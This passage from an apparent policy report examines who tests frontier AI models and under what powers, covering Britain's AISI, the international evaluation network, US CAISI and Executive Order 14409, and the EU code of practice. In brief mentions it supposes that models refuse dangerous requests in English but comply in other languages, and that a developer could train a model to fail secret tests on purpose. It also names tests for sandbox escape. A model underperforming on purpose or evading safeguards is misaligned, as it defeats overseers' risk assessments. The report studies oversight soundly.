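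A Commons committee went further on frontier models in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, make companies report incidents or halt a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the result.

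The committee therefore disagrees with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wanted AISI itself to be able to block releases. Companies currently give AISI versions of their models without safeguards and help it use them. They might be more guarded with testers who could ban their products, and a law can compel a company to hand over a model more easily than it can compel that kind of help. Keeping testing separate from regulation could preserve this cooperation, but it would help less if every serious finding went straight to the regulator, because developers would soon treat the two bodies as one.

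The government hasn't adopted either plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He called for international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI had briefed him in a letter. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. In early December 2026, Britain still had no law specifically for frontier models.

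### The international network

Burnham also promised that AISI would propose international standards for testing. AISI already coordinates the group most likely to discuss them, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members founded the network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when they dropped "safety" from the name. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

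The members have tested models together, mainly to learn how to test them. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in another language, and a country whose language few testers speak could easily miss this if it worked alone. The same three countries led a later exercise on AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

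In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for third-party evaluators. It advises them to write down what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and then to read through the benchmark's questions and consider whether the model could have seen them in training. Evaluators should always score different models' answers by the same rules. They may vary the prompts if they want to find each model's full ability, because a prompt that suits one model can limit another's performance.

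The most specific advice concerns elicitation. Testers who try many prompts and report the best score on the same questions are partly reporting luck, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. The guidance tells them to split the questions into separate sets: a handful to explore with, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody should look at beforehand, for the final score. On a 200-question test, that might mean 4, 146 and 50 questions. This stops lucky prompt choices from inflating the final score, but makes it less precise. For a model that gets half the answers right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way on 50 questions, compared with 7 on all 200. A legal threshold would need a large test to make up for the lost precision, and the guidance notes that the number of questions matters more than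 the percentages.

Evaluators should also keep full records, report their uncertainty, and check a sample of any marking done by AI against human judgement. Early results should be broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and evaluators should investigate large gaps. This is sensible because a model can perform badly if it was set up wrongly. But evaluators who look for errors only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

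The guidance leaves out much of what a regulator of frontier AI would need. It covers existing automated tests but excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. AISI says the members will turn to agents next.

Companies aren't members of the network, but they attended its meetings in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026. The guidance builds on a draft by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, and NIST (2026) describes CAISI's measurement work as done "in close concert with industry" and the scientific community. NIST also says that CAISI will use the network to advocate for American interests. A developer that shaped the American draft could therefore influence the advice that evaluators follow in Nairobi or Canberra. The published recommendations don't seem to reflect such influence, because most are ordinary scientific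 practice and several would make it harder to produce misleadingly favourable results for a model. The choice of method will be more contentious when the network covers agents and safeguards, because it can determine whether a product looks dangerous.

### Institutes in other countries

India and China are outside the network but have bodies of their own. The table describes these two and four of the network's members as they were set up in 2024 and 2025.

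| Country | Host body | Access to models | Powers over release | Industry's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency | By agreement | None | Uses the institute's guides to testing |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | By agreement | None | Helps to develop test tools through the government-backed AI Verify Foundation |
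| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | By agreement | None | Belongs to a research consortium with universities |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | By agreement | None | Research partner; public bodies direct the main programmes |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | By agreement | None | Partner in a network built mainly around universities |
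| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing laboratories and universities | Through its members | None | Works with individual members on tests and standards |

The institutes differ more in where they are housed than in their powers. Singapore put its institute in a university and South Korea put its in a state laboratory, which may give researchers more independence from ministers than AISI's have, but neither institute has a right to see unreleased models. Most of these countries also have less bargaining power than Britain, which secured promises from the companies early and has spent heavily on testers whose findings the companies want.

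Where a government has legal power to punish AI companies, that power belongs to a different body from the one that studies frontier models. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026, which its science ministry enforces. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, though these checks mostly concern prohibited content. The Commons committee proposes a similar separation between research and enforcement for Britain.

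## Who tests frontier models for the United States government?

American companies build most of the frontier models that other countries' institutes want to test, but the US government spends much less on testing than the British government does. It also divides the work between two bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, has been responsible for deciding which models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. Neither body can make a developer hand over a model.

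### From safety institute to industry contact

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium in which companies, universities and other organisations could advise it on measuring AI safety. The consortium grew from about 200 partners to about 280. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether the academics and companies in it ever changed each other's minds.

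In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards and signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American AI with adversaries' AI, looks for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and coordinates testing with other agencies. It represents American interests abroad, where it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

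CAISI's task of arguing against foreign regulation of American models can conflict with its testing. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model and published the finding, foreign governments would have a new argument for regulating the model, and CAISI would then have to argue against them.

In May 2026 the consortium also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the NIST AI Consortium. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that it now has six task groups. One will write "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST then submits to the private sector-led standards process. NIST admits technically capable organisations on a first-come, first-served basis, which stops officials from choosing favourites but does nothing to balance companies with universities.

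### What developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024, giving NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't name the earlier partners, but they are presumably OpenAI and Anthropic.

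Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release and carry out other research. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers could ask about a real weapon instead of the kind of harmless substitute AISI uses. But the agreements support only "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with a finding can ignore it.

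By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but the public has seen few of the results. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions two assessments, both of Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. An innocent explanation is that CAISI needs no company's permission to test a downloadable model and has no confidential access to protect. Even so, CAISI advises American developers privately about their models' faults while publishing reports on their Chinese competitors' models.

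The administration ended publication of even those reports in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The ban may have started later or exempted Chinese models at first, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 still appeared after Z.ai released the model on 16 June. Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the new agreements, without explanation.

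CAISI's recent influence on the models is hard to see. In 2025 it found faults in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day. But when Transformer reviewed the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, it found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may have found faults that the companies couldn't mention, especially if it used classified information. According to Transformer, AISI also has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan.

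OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). A company that wanted a weak tester would have little reason to do that, but a strong federal tester would also help developers argue that separate state rules are unnecessary.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, but the White House removed him four days later. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The government was then in an open dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted it because the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News'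 *Third AI leader out in a year*.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping a recent Anthropic employee out of this job. The director oversees tests of Anthropic's models and its competitors' unreleased models. Even a scrupulous director might trust former colleagues' methods too readily, and xAI might hesitate to send a model without safeguards to someone who had recently worked for a rival. A rule against hiring directors from the companies they would test could prevent these problems, but it would also exclude many people who know how to do the work.

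But the White House doesn't seem to have applied such a rule. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer still listed him in the post after Burns had gone. Trump's first two senior AI advisers in his second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors. Officials could easily have found out who Burns's former employer was before appointing him, and they could have asked him to stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

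Political interference therefore explains the reported facts better, though a real worry about conflicts of interest could also have played a part. Either way, the next director knows that the White House's opinion of one developer can end the appointment. That could make the director reluctant to publish a good result for Anthropic or a bad one for a company the president likes.

Burns's successor as CAISI director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent head and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was doing both jobs.

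### The second renaming

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. The new term covers the same technology because the order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

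The mandate has hardly changed with the new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A change in whom the staff answer to may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think CAISI would gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Both are possible, and because the arrangement is informal, no published terms show how far the White House can intervene.

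### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The NSA got its role from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected a broader version a few hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. That version reportedly would have given the government 90 days with a new model (TechTarget, 2026), while the final order gives it at most 30.

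The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, and therefore CAISI, has only a consulting role.

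The NSA director then decides, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. They are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, which can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

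The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October, for example, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the public launch, so the banks could have months to prepare or only a day.

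A developer whose model crosses the threshold has no duty to ask for a determination, grant access or change the model, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The scheme also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

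The bar on licensing applies only to that section of the order, and the government has other powers. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the result as a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence on the decision, which several of the president's advisers were fighting over. A developer that refuses a voluntary review knows that the government can use export controls in this way. De Mooy suspects that companies have been complying because resisting would be worse for them.

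### A framework nobody can read

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It invited companies to a briefing the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. If so, the developers had less influence over the final text than one might expect in a voluntary scheme, although Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble tests already under way. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

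Security is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A realistic hacking test may reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and how it would exploit them. Published questions also end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. And a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them so that it stays below the threshold.

De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some technical details, but argues that it could still publish the threshold. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes the encryption strength or computing performance at which a product needs a licence, and keeps its assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect, because a manufacturer knows an encryption key's length from its own design, whereas "able to break into a defended network" means little without a test. But the government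 could at least name the types of capability that count and the standard of evidence it uses. De Mooy also suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

Most of De Mooy's other proposals concern procedure, where secrecy is harder to defend because the information wouldn't help an attacker. The order doesn't specify when the 30 days start or what happens when they end. She wants the developer to be free to release the model after the 30 days unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and the outcomes.

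### One office in two roles

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It is not entirely clear from the order that the director sets the standard. The order tells the three departments to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold or the decision about each model. IAPS, a think tank, takes this to mean that several agencies set the threshold and the director then decides which models are covered. On that reading, the NSA would still help set the threshold that its own director applies.

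The NSA may also want to use the models whose dangers it assesses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA may therefore see a model's hacking ability as a reason to use it.

The Federation would remedy this by adding an assessor between the developers and the agencies. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, would give this work to federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the qualifications for a "trusted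 partner", a status that now has no public criteria. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, according to De Mooy.

These centres would be well placed to find technical errors, such as a faulty task or a badly chosen number of attempts. They would be less independent of the government, because the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already gives them contracts. The plan protects the test more against influence from developers than against pressure from the agency whose work the centres would check. The assessors would also need time, and a review of at most 30 days leaves little.

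### What Congress might do instead

Only Congress can turn these arrangements into lasting legal requirements. Proposals to do so differ on who would write the tests, who would run them, and what would happen after a bad result.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would change the least. It would write CAISI into law, so that a hostile administration couldn't easily abolish it, and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding that amount. CAISI would still design and run its own tests by agreement with developers. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. In related talks, some lawmakers considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

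The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious but has not been introduced. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST. CAISI would then license and oversee independent organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would influence the tests indirectly, since its power to grant licences would let it decide what a competent audit includes.

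On 14 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration asking for mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they want agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and for attempts to escape a sealed test environment.

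| Proposal | Who writes the test | Who runs it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | The NSA, CISA and the Treasury | The government; the NSA director decides which models are covered | An invitation to give the government early access |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | CAISI, by agreement | Advice that the developer can ignore |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Auditors, under CAISI's licensing rules | Licensed auditors | Recommendations that the developer can reject |
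| Cantwell and Rounds's request | Federal agencies | Federal agencies and independent testers | A breach of a mandatory standard |

Only the senators' request, made in a letter rather than a bill, would make a bad test result binding. Under the Great American AI Act, a developer could break the law by having no auditor, but not by releasing a model its auditor considered dangerous.

The elections of 3 November 2026 changed the prospects of all these bills. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, any bill the old one hasn't passed will lapse. The Great American AI Act was already in trouble, because most Democrats thought its draft would override too many state AI laws.

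Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also extend incident reporting and require audits when a developer uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

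Democrats haven't settled who would lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their powers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills. If Trump vetoed a testing law, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

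## How did the European Union write its code of practice with companies and researchers?

The European Union has a binding testing law of the kind Congress is still debating. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", attack them to look for faults, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't specify how good an evaluation has to be, so the EU left the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with advice from about 1,000 participants.

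### The law behind the code

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) describes three ways for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. It can follow the code, if the authorities find it adequate. Once a suitable harmonised standard exists, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, it can follow that. Or it can persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough.

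A harmonised standard would protect a developer better than the code does, because following one creates a "presumption of conformity" and the authorities would have to show that the developer had broken the law. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) says that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and describes the code as a bridge until standards exist. But according to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty.

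Signing the code was voluntary, but every developer had to obey the Act, which gave both the developers and the Commission some bargaining power. The large developers could refuse to sign and leave the Commission with a code that hardly anyone used. If the drafting failed, the Commission could write common rules itself, and the companies would probably have had less say in those.

### Who took part

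Developers could take part if they sold models in the EU or could show that they planned to. Academics could also apply, as could other companies, campaign groups and copyright holders that had signed the EU's register of lobbyists. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

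The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047 in California, led the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, who had argued for a high standard of proof, was a vice-chair of the transparency and copyright group. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that the AI Office chose the chairs partly for their independence, including having no financial interests. Two of the three leaders of California's expert group would have had difficulty meeting that condition because of their company ties.

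The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They discussed each one with the working groups and invited written comments. The opening consultation received 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and less than three on the third, which was hard for an organisation with one person following the work.

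Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round because, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the code is mainly addressed to them. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it, and the AI Office promised everyone else high-level minutes.

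The chairs had good reason to hold these workshops. Developers know what a test costs and which instructions are impossible to follow, but they may be unwilling to explain this in front of hundreds of strangers, including their competitors' customers. However, academics who didn't hear a developer call a test impractical could not dispute the claim or suggest a cheaper way to run the test.

### The complaint about access

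In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving technology companies structural advantages. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with participants and on leaked lobbying papers. It reports that fifteen American companies were invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half of all invitees. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they could submit questions in advance, vote for other people's questions and react with emojis, but could speak only if they had secured a slot. Several participants said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops.

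Campaign groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the accusation. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which explains that developers attended dedicated workshops "in addition to" the general meetings. The Commission could have defended the extra access as useful, since the law treats developers as the code's main audience, but it couldn't convincingly deny that they had it.

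Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. They did, but their numbers mattered little because most people could not speak in the meetings.

The accusations became more serious near the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati claimed that the Commission was meeting separately with leading American companies and showing them the latest text, which others could not see. Both were critics of the process, but their claim is specific. If they are right, the companies could argue about the final wording while campaigners and academics were still arguing about the March draft.

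Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that helped the AI Office, and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The leading firm, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft while it was working on the code. A think tank in the same consortium counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Much of the consultants' work was organising meetings, but participants said the consultants also summarised some of the written comments, and a summary can omit an inconvenient point without anyone noticing.

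Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some organisations praised the process for including so many people but found the drafting too fast and too technical to follow. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the process as a compromise, since the AI Act didn't require the AI Office to include campaign groups.

### What changed between the drafts

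Unequal access matters most if it changed the text of the code. The rule on outside evaluation is a good test of whether it did, because the rule would take developers time and reduce their control over what people learn about their models. Someone who worked on AI governance for a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted the rule, though far less than they resisted the copyright rules. The news site Pulse-Z reported that a coalition including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the drafters to make independent checks mandatory.

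The first draft had a separate measure on independent expert assessment of risks and safeguards. The third draft required developers to obtain an outside assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release, unless they could show that the model was safe enough not to need one.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the requirement but narrowed it. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model alongside the developer's own staff, but they no longer have to assess the overall risk, which also depends on factors such as how many people will use the model and how well the company protects it. A developer may skip the outside tests if its model is no more dangerous than a comparable one that has already gone through a full assessment. It may also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days,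 and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work. But the developer decides how much to pay, how much access to offer and when to start looking, so its search could fail partly because its offer was unattractive, and it could still use the exception. The AI Office would need to see the offer as well as the result of the search.

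The final code is stricter about the quality of tests. Developers must try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would, a standard that at least one company's own policy had left out. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. The companies won exceptions and a narrower duty on outside evaluation, but they didn't get the duty removed.

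The drafters made larger concessions on measurable targets. The first draft planned to attach "key performance indicators" to many of the measures. One indicator might have set the minimum time that outside testers spend with a model. The draft also suggested if-then rules linking capabilities to safeguards. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has no indicators and says not to expect any in the final version. The chairs strengthened the reporting duties instead.

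Dropping fixed indicators made the code harder to enforce, because an official can check a number more easily than a promise to be rigorous. But the indicators might have become outdated, as a target score on SWE-bench Verified would have. That argument doesn't apply to a minimum testing time, which the drafters could have kept.

The code kept if-then rules in a weaker form, requiring a threshold before release but letting the developer set it. Each developer must define levels of risk for its models, decide in advance which are acceptable, and explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

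### The dispute over discrimination

The clearest evidence of lobbying is about which risks developers must assess. The second draft divided risks into those that every developer had to deal with and those it only had to consider. In lobbying papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to go on the optional list, where it appeared in the third draft.

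The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated, and the change makes it likely that they had some influence. But they also had a legal argument. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and even a simple program that ranks job applicants can discriminate. The chairs could have reached the same conclusion without any lobbying.

The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act read it differently, since the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. In March 2025 a group of them wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to use a code to narrow a law that elected representatives had agreed. Fortune (2025) reports that they feared the EU was giving way to American companies and to pressure from the Trump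 administration.

The final text was a compromise. It requires every developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide which of these are serious enough to count. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, concludes that the drafters diluted the code at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. That is slightly too strong for the final version, because developers must at least consider risks to these rights. But a developer can decide that discrimination, for example, is not a systemic risk of its model, and do nothing more.

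### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that the rest would harm innovation. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

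Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it now has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods of complying are adequate.

The need for signatures limited what the drafters could demand. An anonymous campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the developers didn't sign, so the drafters had to concede enough to win them over. But xAI accepted the safety chapter, including its rules on outside evaluation, while objecting to the copyright rules. This suggests that the drafters could have asked for somewhat more on safety without losing many signatures, though nobody can know how much.

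### Waiting for standards

Rules that many parties write together can also be late. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, and the chairs missed it by ten weeks. Developers had only 23 days with the final text before their duties began, although the AI Office couldn't enforce those duties for another year.

The delay was much longer for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Act sets separate requirements for these systems, including ones on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Two private standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, were supposed to work out the details. Their joint committee on AI consists mainly of delegations from national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Many of the delegates work for technology companies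 or consultancies, which can afford to lend staff for years of meetings. Consumer groups and trade unions can join the discussions but have no vote.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed the date. The work was difficult because lawmakers didn't finish the Act until 2024, a year after the request, and delegates from more than thirty countries had to agree on methods for a technology that kept changing. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by giving the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and letting standards skip the usual final vote. This saved time by reducing the broad participation that was supposed to make the standards legitimate.

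A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, arguing that companies couldn't reasonably comply without standards. The resulting law, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to begin. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, a delay of sixteen months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, a delay of a year.

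The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the wider Omnibus largely on lobbying by technology companies. Lobbying and late standards could both have contributed, since the unfinished standards gave companies that wanted a postponement a much better argument for it. This doesn't show that anyone delayed the committee's work on purpose, but when a duty depends on a standard, a company that dislikes the duty benefits from every month its employees spend arguing over the standard.

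This postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models. Companies could rely on the code for those, and the Commission could have written common rules if the code had failed. The EU had a similar power to replace the missing standards for high-risk systems, but it postponed the duties instead.

### What the AI Office can do

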